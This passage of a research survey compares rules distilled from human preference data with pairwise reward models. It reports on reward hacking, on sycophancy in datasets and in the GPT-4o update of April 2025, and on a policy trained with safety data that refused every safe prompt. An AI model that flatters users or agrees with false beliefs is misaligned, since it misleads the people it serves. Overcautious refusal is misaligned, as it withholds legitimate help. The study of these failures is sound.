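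In a second test, Go and colleagues used an existing reward model as the gold reference. They had it label the comparisons, fitted both kinds of reward to those labels, and again picked the best of $n$. The gap between proxy and gold grew for both, but it was smaller for the feature-based models and appeared at larger $n$. The gold reference was itself a neural reward model, so the setup should, if anything, have helped the standard model.

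Finally, Claude 2 compared the best of 16 responses with a random one from the same set. The figures in parentheses are standard errors.

| Reward that picked the response | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pairwise reward model | 58.8% (3.0) | 56.4% (3.7) |
| Features scored by Flan-T5-XL | 74.2% (3.4) | 58.0% (4.5) |
| Features scored by GPT-3.5 (one trial) | 81.0% | 67.2% |

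With the same base model and data, features helped a great deal on HH-RLHF but made no clear difference on SHP. The results support using a few readable features when comparisons are limited. However, they cover only mild optimization, since picking the best of 256 responses gives a KL divergence of about 4.5, and the models are small by current standards. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) reports that automatically found features can replace the hand-picked ones with no loss, and that larger automatic sets do better. But its method doesn't use preference labels to find the features, so it isn't distillation from comparisons either.

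Xia and colleagues ran a newer comparison with much heavier optimization, and the results favored the pairwise (Bradley–Terry) reward model. They trained Qwen3-4B on the same chat prompts for 600 steps with rubrics alone, with the reward model alone, and with combinations of the two, then scored the results on Arena-Hard v2.0.

| Reward | Best checkpoint | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | 70.8 | 67.4 |
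| Rubric with balanced groups | 74.3 | 72.5 |
| Pairwise reward model | 78.0 | 77.1 |
| Rubric plus pairwise reward model | 79.0 | 78.1 |
| Balanced groups plus the reward model's remainder | 81.2 | 79.6 |

The pairwise reward model led the ordinary rubric by almost ten points late in training. It also declined less, with a late average 0.9 points below its peak, compared with 3.4 points for the rubric.

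The amount of data may explain why the two studies disagree. Go and colleagues fitted their reward model to thousands of comparisons, while the other study's model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, belongs to the same series as the scorer trained on 26 million. In theory, a network will overtake a short list of rules as the number of comparisons grows. The choice of test may matter too, since Skywork also beat checklists on an earlier version of Arena-Hard. A very good reward model beat these rubrics, but the rubrics didn't come from Skywork's comparisons, so the result doesn't establish how rules distilled from the same 26 million comparisons would do.

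The last row is Residual Semantic Dimension Completion, the other method that Xia and colleagues propose. It treats the reward model's score as one more group of criteria, after subtracting whatever the rubric groups can predict. For example, if a response scores highly only because it follows instructions, and the rubric already rewards that, little of the score remains, but any part that reflects qualities no criterion mentions stays in the reward. This method gained 2.5 points over the reward model alone, compared with 1.0 for adding the rubric and reward model scores directly. Xia and colleagues tried it only on chat, because they had no ready-made preference model for science or medicine.

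## Sycophancy: evidence from preference data and from a deployed model

Unlike reward hacking, which exploits a gap between the reward and what people prefer, sycophancy can arise without such a gap because annotators may themselves prefer replies that agree with the user. If a set of comparisons contains that preference, distillation could copy it into the rules, reveal it to a reader who removes it, or lose it by accident. Researchers have measured the preference closely but have done much less work on how distillation affects it.

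### Predicting annotators' choices from readable features

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 describe each pair with 23 readable features. These included which response was more truthful, which was more empathetic, and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then predicted the annotators' choices with a logistic regression,

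$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big),$$

where $\phi_i$ is 1, 0 or −1 depending on which response has more of feature $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the fitted weight.

The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a response's probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors in every version of the analysis, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win.

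This regression is a distillation. Like Go and colleagues' feature-based reward, it has a list of criteria, a judge (GPT-4) and a combining step with fitted weights. It kept nearly all of the large reward model's accuracy, but also the bias toward agreement. Used as a reward, the formula would have given the policy higher scores for agreeing with users. The bias was easy to see only because the list included a feature that named it, and a language model that writes its own rules might describe the same tendency in other words.

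Optimizing against a fitted reward had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues used the pairwise reward model from Claude 2's training to pick the best of up to 32 responses. This reduced two kinds of sycophancy: changing an answer to fit the user's guess and repeating the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, repeating the user's mistake became more common, as did giving warmer feedback on work the user claimed to like. Some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began.

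The researchers also made a "non-sycophantic" version of the reward model by adding to its input a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers. This version consistently picked less sycophantic responses than the original did, so a written request can change which responses even a fitted model rewards.

In a further test on 266 common misconceptions, the reward model preferred a sycophantic reply to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. The sycophantic replies were unusually persuasive because each was the best of 4,096 samples. Crowd workers, who had no internet access, also chose the truthful reply less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They weren't the users who held the false beliefs, so some of them may have been fooled by a good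 argument rather than pleased by agreement, and the labels don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Agreement with users who are right

Agreeing with a user is often correct, so when Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) repeated the audit on three datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid. On 299 examples, the model's judgment of whether the agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human labelers 92% of the time.

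The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one. Community Alignment is a dataset with annotators from five countries.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
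| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement therefore comes from cases where the user is right. Chatbot Arena is the worrying exception, because its voters favored agreement most strongly on invalid moral claims. These voters are also real users judging answers to their own questions, whereas HH-RLHF's crowd workers only imagined themselves in that role. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a model can learn to associate agreement with reward in general, even from a dataset full of valid claims.

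These figures also suggest that an automatic filter would keep a rule favoring agreement but rank it below broader rules. Leaving ties aside, the preferred response was the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, which is close to the figure for the invented agreement rule that survived filtering in the theory section. The rule would apply only to conversations that contain a claim, which are about 22% of HH-RLHF and 12% of Chatbot Arena if the researchers sampled their maximum of 50,000 examples per dataset. That is enough to pass ICAI's 10% coverage threshold in both, but the rule's net gain would be only about 4% and 2% of all pairs. By comparison, the rule favoring lengthy responses has a net gain of about 14% on Chatbot Arena. A five-rule constitution could therefore easily leave agreement out, while a 30-rule list would be more likely to include it.

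### How training enlarges a small preference

Six percentage points sounds harmless, but optimization can turn a small advantage in reward into a large change in behavior. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the size of the change for a policy that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty with weight $\beta$. Suppose that on prompts with a false belief, the starting model agrees with probability $p$. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing responses and $m_0$ the average over its correcting ones. Training then changes the probability of agreement by

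$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

A feature that raises a response's chance of winning from 50% to 56% adds about 0.24 to its Bradley–Terry score. If that is the only difference in reward between agreeing and correcting, and $\beta = 0.1$, then $m_1 \approx 11$ and $m_0 = 1$. A model that agreed with 10% of false beliefs before training would then agree with 55% afterward, though both the 10% and the value of $\beta$ are invented for illustration. Corrections often earn reward for being truthful, which makes agreement less likely. The factor $p(1-p)$ also means that the rate would rise only slightly in a model that almost never agrees with false beliefs.

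To see which effect is stronger, Shapira and colleagues used many prompts that paired a factual question with a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models scored the agreeing responses higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring response from larger and larger samples increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. A mixture of the two kinds of prompt could explain why Sharma and colleagues saw some forms of sycophancy rise and others fall.

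Fitted scores also reflect how decisively a response wins, which a count of wins ignores. For example, if nine in ten agreeing replies are mild and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is dangerous and wins 1% of the time, agreement wins 54% of the comparisons. A filter that counts wins would keep the rule "agree with the user", and the rule would then apply to the dangerous replies too. A Bradley–Terry fit scores the mild replies 0.4 above the correction and the dangerous ones 4.6 below it. Training on that score would still encourage mild sycophancy but suppress the dangerous kind.

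Shapira and colleagues see their results as a reason to use explicit rules or oversight by models, so that the reward doesn't inherit annotators' biases. That argument applies to rules people write independently, but not to rules distilled from the same annotators' choices.

### Sycophancy that no single comparison shows

Distillation examines one pair at a time, so it can reveal only what is visible in individual pairs. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied pairs that show no obvious sycophancy. They asked OLMo-3-7B, an open model, factual questions that it answered correctly, then had the user object. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

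Only 4% of the DPO data had more than one turn, and 11 examples contained a factual correction by the user, none of them sycophantic. In half of the main training pairs, Qwen3-32B had written every preferred response and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. The larger model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, while swapping the preferred and rejected responses produced a rate of 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy. Filtering out up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect.

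A model asked to explain these labels would probably write rules about accuracy and completeness, and a reader would find nothing to delete. The rules might therefore leave out the sycophancy, which would be an advantage of distillation. But a developer who used them to choose between the same two responses would mostly pick Qwen3-32B's again, and DPO would train on nearly the same pairs. To keep this signal out, the developer would also need different responses, such as ones sampled from the policy itself.

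Some sycophancy arises before preference training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints from five model families. Every base model, with no instruction or preference training, shifted toward an answer that someone in the prompt claimed was right, and shifted further for a professor than for an unreliable source. Base models largely did not drop a correct answer after an objection that gave no reason, but every later checkpoint showed this behavior, including those with only supervised training. Better preference data or better rules might make models less likely to give in to such objections, but they can't be expected to prevent the shift toward claimed answers that base models already show.

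### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed model is an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI finished rolling out in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

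OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, along with memory changes and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that user ratings can favor agreeable answers.

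A made-up example shows how this could happen without any change to the primary signal. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer one point below a candid one, and user ratings score it 0.6 points above. With equal weights, the candid answer wins by 0.4 points. If the ratings count double, the flattering answer wins by 0.2.

OpenAI's tests before launch didn't catch the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but this trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it partly measured the same approval that the new reward signal encouraged. OpenAI released the model even though some expert testers said it felt slightly off.

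OpenAI first changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before each conversation), then restored the earlier model. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release even when user trials look good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an optional early-access phase for some updates.

It's unclear from this one case how much each change contributed, because OpenAI made several at once and published no runs that separate them. OpenAI also calls its explanation an early assessment. Memory may also have contributed, since OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that placing a short profile of the user directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models they tested, by an average of seven percentage points. The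 case also isn't evidence that distilled rules work better than pairwise reward models, because users give thumbs ratings to single answers, not pairs, and OpenAI doesn't explain how its primary signal works.

The episode does show that writing down a rule isn't enough to prevent the behavior. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. A written rule affects training only to the extent that the reward enforces it, and here other signals apparently outweighed any such enforcement.

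### A bias with a pleasant name

If annotators like agreement, an automatic process might record this as "be supportive", a rule few readers would delete. A list that DeepSeek v3.1 distilled from PRISM already includes a similar rule, which favors responses that express understanding of the user's concern. That rule becomes harmful if the judge applies it to more than tone and counts a correction as a lack of understanding. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the update, OpenAI acknowledges a similar risk in a design goal, writing that trying to be useful or supportive can have unintended side effects.

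Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effect of training on such values. They searched about 3,600 values for ones likely to make a judge favor sycophancy and chose 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus, whose instructions did not mention sycophancy, wrote a rubric for each. Its supportiveness rubric rewarded responses that "validate" the user's views, and its social harmony rubric rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong about the facts.

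For each value, the researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, one on a rubric that emphasized the value and one on a rubric that emphasized its opposite. They then counted how often each model agreed inappropriately in response to about 3,300 messages designed to elicit such agreement.

| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Value emphasized (average of 20) | 39.9% |
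| Neutral | 37.9% |
| Opposite emphasized (average of 20) | 36.9% |

The emphasized version produced more inappropriate agreement for all 20 values, with the largest gap, six points, for supportiveness. The average gap grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000, with no sign of leveling off. But the researchers had picked these values to produce the effect, and the average increase over the neutral rubric was only two points. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gap was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. The experiment also used one small model, and its rubrics came from the names of values rather than from comparisons.

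A pleasant-sounding rule can make a policy more sycophantic, though the effect here was modest. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) also found that training for warmth increases sycophancy. The harm is easier to detect when the rule spells it out. Claude's full rubric for social harmony would alarm a careful reader, whereas a ten-word ICAI rule favoring harmony would leave the harmful part to the judge's interpretation.

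### A reader who finds the bias

A reader can remove the bias only if a rule expresses it and the reader recognizes it. No study seems to have given people a distilled list of rules and counted how often they spotted one that rewards sycophancy. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. It defined a reward's criteria in advance, then looked for the bias in the reward's weights.

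The researchers turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 rubric items and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scored responses on each item and separately ranked the same responses using the constitution. The researchers then fitted one weight per item to the rankings. A positive weight on a sycophancy item means that sycophancy raises a response's reward, whatever the rules were meant to do.

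Sycophancy is hard to score from one response, because a model may agree with a user for good reasons. So the grader also saw new responses to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and scored how much the substance changed. In the antibiotics example, it would compare the original reply with replies to someone who asks about treating a cold but doesn't claim that antibiotics help.

Gaebler and colleagues found an incentive for sycophancy in the fitted reward. When they replaced it with a penalty, the trained models became much less sensitive to users' opinions, including on topics absent from training. This is good evidence that developers can use readable criteria to find and correct the bias. It doesn't show that distillation would produce a readable sycophancy rule, because the criterion here came from the constitution and the rankings determined only its weight.

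The same study also compares rubric-based rewards with ordinary reward models, but on gender bias rather than sycophancy. When the labels favored one gender, ordinary reward models largely reproduced the bias, while rubric-based rewards passed on much less of it to the trained model. A preference for one gender may have few ways to affect a score based on a list of legitimate criteria. A preference for agreement could affect the score more easily, since agreement resembles legitimate criteria such as supportiveness and empathy.

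### A judge that defers to the user

Even a list with no bad rules needs a judge to apply it, and the judge reads the user's message along with the response. If the judge accepts the user's claim that antibiotics cure colds, it may give Response A no credit for correcting that claim. This is a realistic concern because claims in the prompt influenced all the base models that Yao and colleagues tested. But they tested how the models answered questions, and a model may be less influenced by such claims when it grades an answer than when it writes one.

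Gaebler and colleagues provide more direct evidence. The models that ranked the responses had a constitution that discourages sycophancy, yet the weights fitted to their rankings still rewarded it. Correcting the list of rules can't fix this error if the same judge misapplies the corrected rule. It might help to hide the user's opinion from the judge where the task allows it, or to compare responses with and without the opinion, as Gaebler and colleagues did.

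### The comparison that is missing

No published study seems to have tested whether policies trained on distilled rules are more or less sycophantic than policies trained on a pairwise reward model fitted to the same comparisons. Such a test would need at least four rewards.

| Reward | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Pairwise reward model | Sycophancy passed on by the raw comparisons |
| Judge without rules | The judge's own contribution |
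| Distilled rules after automatic filtering | Sycophancy that survives distillation |
| The same rules after a person edits them | How much of it a reader catches |

The researchers could plant a known amount of bias by changing a fixed share of labels to favor agreement with false beliefs, without telling the person who edits the rules. All four policies should start from the same model and learn from responses they sample themselves, since Blank and colleagues showed that another model's responses can carry their own sycophancy. The policies should also be about equally far from the starting model when the researchers compare them. Repeating the runs with a second judge would show how much the result depends on the judge.

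The evaluation should include false claims, true claims and objections to correct answers, so that a policy can't score well by contradicting everyone. It should also check that the policy hasn't just become cold. *FIGS* (2026), a test of longer conversations, scores sycophancy separately from whether a reply acknowledges the fear or hurt a user has disclosed. With 3,300 test messages and rates near 38%, the standard error of the difference between two policies is about 1.2 percentage points. Researchers could probably detect a gap of three points, but they would have to train each policy several times to show that the reward caused the gap, rather than chance differences between runs.

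## Correcting a mistake: editing rules compared with changing the data

To correct a fault in a trained model, a developer has to notice it, find its cause, change the reward and confirm that the policy has changed. Written rules make the reward quick to change but help less with the other steps. Developers who train on raw comparisons now have their own tools for finding faults.

Suppose a policy has learned to overuse long lists. A user asks whether basil can stay outside overnight and gets three headings and eleven bullet points. The policy may well have learned this from annotators. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) found that headings, lists and bold text raise a response's predicted win rate on Chatbot Arena by 19 percentage points, after adjusting for length.

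| Step | Distilled rules | Pairwise reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the fault | Read the rules or the policy's answers | Read the policy's answers, or search the comparisons for patterns |
| Locate its cause | Find the rules whose verdicts favor lists | Find the pairs that a list won without being useful |
| Change the reward | Rewrite a rule or lower its weight | Relabel or add pairs, then fit the model again |
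| Confirm the change | Train a policy and examine its answers | Train a policy and examine its answers |

If a model trained on rules uses too many lists, the cause may be a rule such as "prefer well-organized responses", which is easy to overlook. But if the judge gives a separate verdict on each rule, the developer can take pairs of responses that differ in formatting and see which rules lead the judge to prefer the list. The repair might be "use a list only for steps or for items the reader will compare", which still allows lists in recipes.

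To correct a pairwise reward model's bias toward formatting, the developer has to change the labels. A 19-point effect means that the formatted response wins about 595 of every 1,000 pairs in which only one response has the formatting. Flipping the labels on 95 of those wins would make the two styles win equally often. Flipping 95 at random would also penalize lists that helped, so the developer would want to flip pairs in which the winning response split a two-sentence answer into bullets.

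Some people may also not consider this a fault. In the Community Alignment dataset, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers the predicted win rate by 48 points, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. No other feature they examined varied as much between annotators. Fitting a separate weight for this feature to each annotator, using up to 16 of that person's conversations, slightly improved predictions. A developer could therefore let users choose the format and leave the shared reward as it is.

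### Why the policy needs more training either way

A reward affects a policy only during training, so editing a rule afterward doesn't remove a habit that is already in the policy's weights. If the reward is used to pick the best of several answers each time the model responds, a new rule takes effect at once. A developer can also address the habit with an instruction in the system prompt. Otherwise, editing a rule makes the reward easier to correct, but the developer still has to retrain the policy.

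The model that the new training starts from also matters. Suppose the original model uses lists in 30% of its answers, the faulty reward gives lists an extra 0.2 points, and $\beta = 0.1$. If answers with and without lists are otherwise alike, Shapira and colleagues' formula for sycophancy also applies to lists, and the trained policy uses them in 76% of its answers.

Now the developer deletes the rule, so lists earn nothing extra. Training again from the original model gives 30%. But if training continues from the faulty policy and the KL penalty also refers to that policy, the share stays at 76%, because nothing in the reward opposes lists. Getting back to 30% would take a penalty of 0.2 points, and another round with the same penalty, measured from the corrected policy, would overshoot to about 5%. (All these numbers are invented.)

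The judge also has to be run again after a rule is edited. If a developer has stored a separate verdict for each rule on a fixed set of responses, only the edited rule needs new verdicts. In reinforcement learning, however, the policy writes new responses, so the judge has to grade them on every rule again.

### A reward model that follows new rules

Editing a rule saves work in correcting the reward only if the model applying the rule follows the edit. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to follow whatever principle it is given, then tested it on principles that were not in its training data.

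Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, and used 150 for training and 50 for a test called RABench. Ten language models, instructed to follow a given principle, wrote responses to each prompt. Four strong language models then ranked the responses by how well they followed the principle, and an algorithm found an order that at least three of the four supported. For RABench, two people checked each ranking, and Yu and colleagues kept only the 1,002 rankings that both accepted, equivalent to 31,806 pairs.

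The table gives the share of pairs each model ordered correctly. For RM-Bench, Yu and colleagues told every model to put factual accuracy ahead of length and presentation.

| Model | RABench | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (plain scorer) | 63.0% | 72.6% | 52.6% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 (plain scorer) | 71.4% | 71.7% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 71.3% | 75.0% | 74.4% |
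| RewardAnything, from Qwen3-8B | 81.9% | 86.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% | 77.4% | 69.5% |

Training added more than ten points on unfamiliar principles, which is good evidence that one judge can apply new rules without retraining. But some of the score on RABench probably reflects general quality, since stronger models tend to both write better answers and follow instructions better. That may be how a plain scorer reached 71%. GPT-4.1 was one of the four models that ranked the test responses and supplied the training labels, so the test favors both of the top models. On RM-Bench, Xie and colleagues' setup of Qwen3-8B scored 86.9% without rules, so much of the improvement there may come from better judging in general.

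Yu and colleagues also reworded a principle and measured the effect on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the worse response has the better style. The judge was right 82.5% of the time when the principle made accuracy the only criterion, 81.6% when length counted only as a tiebreaker, and notably less often when length and accuracy counted equally. Asking for responses that are "accurate and detailed" could even work worse than the vague instruction "Good responses are preferred". The best wording in that comparison also explained how to rank the criteria when they conflict. A developer who corrects the list problem by adding "but stay thorough" could therefore undo part of the fix.

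In a case study, Yu and colleagues trained a policy on one new safety principle, with 2,000 prompts and no preference labels. The principle called for refusing harmful requests gently, offering alternatives and answering safe requests. Compared with the original model and a policy trained on a Skywork reward model, the new policy wrongly refused slightly fewer safe prompts, and more of its refusals offered an alternative. This shows that a written principle can guide training, but Yu and colleagues didn't edit the principle and train again, so they didn't test whether editing a principle corrects a mistake.

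### Adding and reweighting rules at OpenAI

OpenAI designed an older system, rule-based rewards, with correction in mind. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted to update safety behavior without collecting or relabeling large amounts of data each time the policy on unsafe requests changed. They had seen errors in human labels that were expensive to fix. In one experiment, some annotators favored replies about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which wouldn't have helped users elsewhere.

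They broke the desired behavior into small yes/no *propositions*, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". A language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each proposition is true of response $c$ to prompt $p$, and a linear model adds the results to the score of an ordinary reward model:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c).$$

The features also include combined classes, such as "ideal" and "disallowed". To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues generated responses of known quality, including a perfect refusal and one with the disallowed content, and penalized the model whenever a better response didn't outscore a worse one by at least one point. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category are enough. People still had to label 518 responses, which the researchers used to tune the prompts for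 the propositions. The judge also had to be strong, since accuracy on the propositions fell from 94% with the largest model to 75% with the next largest.

They tested two kinds of change to the rule-based reward and trained a new policy after each. In one, they added rules to a reward model that had made the policy too cautious. In the other, they kept the rules and multiplied hand-set weights by ten.

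| Reward | Avoids disallowed content | Answers safe requests | Refuses in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model with human safety labels | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% |
| The same, plus rules | 96.2% | 91.7% | 83.5% |
| Helpfulness reward model, plus rules with fitted weights | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Helpfulness reward model, plus rules with hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| The same, with those weights multiplied by ten | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |

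(The paper's table appears to swap the headings of the first two measures. The order here follows its text and main results.)

Adding rules to the overcautious reward model made the policy answer 16 percentage points more of the safe requests, as the researchers intended, but the policy also produced disallowed content more often and refused in the right style less often. Multiplying the weights by ten greatly improved style but made the policy refuse more safe requests. Both changes had side effects on measures that a developer might not have checked. The automatic scores use the same propositions as the reward, so other side effects could go undetected. However, human evaluators also found a good balance between safety and usefulness in a larger policy trained with fitted weights.

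Changing readable criteria can therefore change the policy, as it also did when Gaebler and colleagues penalized sycophancy. But neither team distilled its criteria from comparisons, so it is unclear from their results how well this works for distilled rules.

### Finding the comparisons behind a fault

Before settling on the labels in the table, Mu and colleagues had a much worse problem with human comparisons. Their first policy refused every safe prompt in the evaluation. They noticed this only after reinforcement learning had finished, and traced it to a gap in the data. Only a third of the safe prompts had an example of a refusal that ranked low, so the reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones. This imbalance caused the refusals even though safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's training set.

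No existing label was wrong, so relabeling wouldn't have helped. Instead, for every safe prompt, the researchers replaced one of the weaker responses with one of about 50 refusals they had written, then retrained the reward model and the policy. The new policy stopped refusing everything, but it still refused many safe requests.

Movva and colleagues' method can reveal gaps like this before anyone trains a model. It measures how paired responses differ separately from which of those differences annotators prefer. If no pair contains both a refusal and an answer, the labels can't show which of the two annotators prefer.

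The method uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that converts a long vector of numbers into a few active features. Its input is the difference between the embeddings of the two responses, and it learns 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A language model reads five pairs with high values on a feature and describes how the responses differ. A second model then labels other pairs using only that description, and the researchers keep the feature if those labels match its values well enough. A logistic regression estimates how each feature affects the choice, with length held constant.

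Across seven datasets, the features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model fitted to the same data reached 0.766. By the paper's calculation, the features achieve 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. That is a lot for four active features per pair, but about a third of the improvement still has no readable explanation, and a fault could be in that part. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems, because embeddings are unlikely to reveal whether an answer is right.

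On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request had the largest effect of any feature, lowering a response's predicted win rate by 31 points. In many of these pairs, one response properly refused and the other gave unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe response. Movva and colleagues flipped the labels on up to 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2's safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%). Accuracy on the other subjects, including math and instruction following, didn't change detectably.

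This is the best evidence that developers can correct pairwise training without replacing it with rules. Developers had to read a short list of features, choose one and flip some labels, which isn't much harder than editing a constitution. However, the corrected reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The researchers also tested only the reward model, so they didn't confirm that a policy would become safer.

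The corrected labels also changed other models' ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points on Arena's rating scale and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A developer who tests a repaired policy against the old labels may therefore conclude that the repair made it worse.

Other methods look for faults inside the reward model. *SAFER* (2025) identifies 32 safety-related features in a reward model's activations, uses them to score each comparison, then alters the dataset and trains new reward models. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) estimates how a model's output would change if the developer removed or reweighted one training example. For the list problem, these estimates could identify the comparisons that contribute most to the high score for bullet points. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward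 model with readable features, each with a weight in the final score. In principle, a developer could lower one of those weights much as they would lower the weight of a rule.

### When a readable rule misleads its reader

The main objection to editing rules is that changing the text may not change the outcome. Clifford and colleagues argue that a list of principles is not yet a decision rule, because much depends on the judge and the combining step. If a developer deletes the rule about well-organized responses, a judge biased toward bullet points can still favor them under "clear and easy to follow".

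Readable features have the same weakness. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* labels one feature "Guidance and support", but two of its three sample passages are polite sign-offs, one ending with "Take care!", and the third is about storytelling. A developer who lowered that feature's weight to discourage excessive advice might mostly make responses end more abruptly.

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) tested whether people can correct a preference model by editing what it has inferred about them. About 450 participants made 20 choices between responses to moral dilemmas, and another group of about 450 chose between movies. After each choice, some participants saw three inferences in plain language, such as a preference for emotional depth, and could keep or remove each one. Others could change each inference's strength on a five-level scale. The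 researchers compared the model's predictions with and without these edits.

| Type of edit | Change in accuracy, dilemmas | Change in accuracy, movies |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove an inference | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Change its strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

Three of the four results are clear gains. The fourth is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but those participants preferred, by a wide margin, the summary of their tastes that included their edits. People can evidently find a description convincing even when it predicts their choices no better. These participants were also describing their own tastes, whereas a developer who edits a constitution is guessing how a change in wording will affect a judge's verdicts on thousands of prompts.

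Developers can address this objection by testing the judge and the combining step along with the rules. For the list problem, they could write 400 answers, each in a prose version and a list version with the same content. A judge with no preference would choose the list about half the time, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Running the test before and after the edit shows whether the new wording changed the verdicts, and running it with a second judge or a different combining step shows how much the result depends on them. The test should include recipes and other cases where a list is better, so that a judge that always chooses prose doesn't pass.

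The developer can run the same test on a pairwise reward model, so rules have no advantage in detecting the fault this way. Rules do make a failure easier to trace if the judge gives a verdict on each one and a fixed formula combines the verdicts. If the judge instead reads the whole list and picks a winner, the developer knows only that the edit failed. The test also covers only existing answers. A policy might replace bullet points with strings of one-line paragraphs, and the developer would discover this only by training the policy and reading its answers.

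### Why developers should keep the comparisons

The comparisons are still needed after distillation. Without them, nobody can check whether the rules describe what annotators chose, or look for preferences that the first distillation missed. Movva and colleagues' method found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as ICAI, including the unsafe preferences on Chatbot Arena, which ICAI had missed. A developer who had run ICAI and then deleted the comparisons couldn't have found those unsafe preferences.

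Comparison data can also include useful records that a ten-word rule does not preserve, such as who made each choice and why. The estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs required knowing which annotator made each choice. Some annotators in Community Alignment also explained their choices, and 60% of those explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

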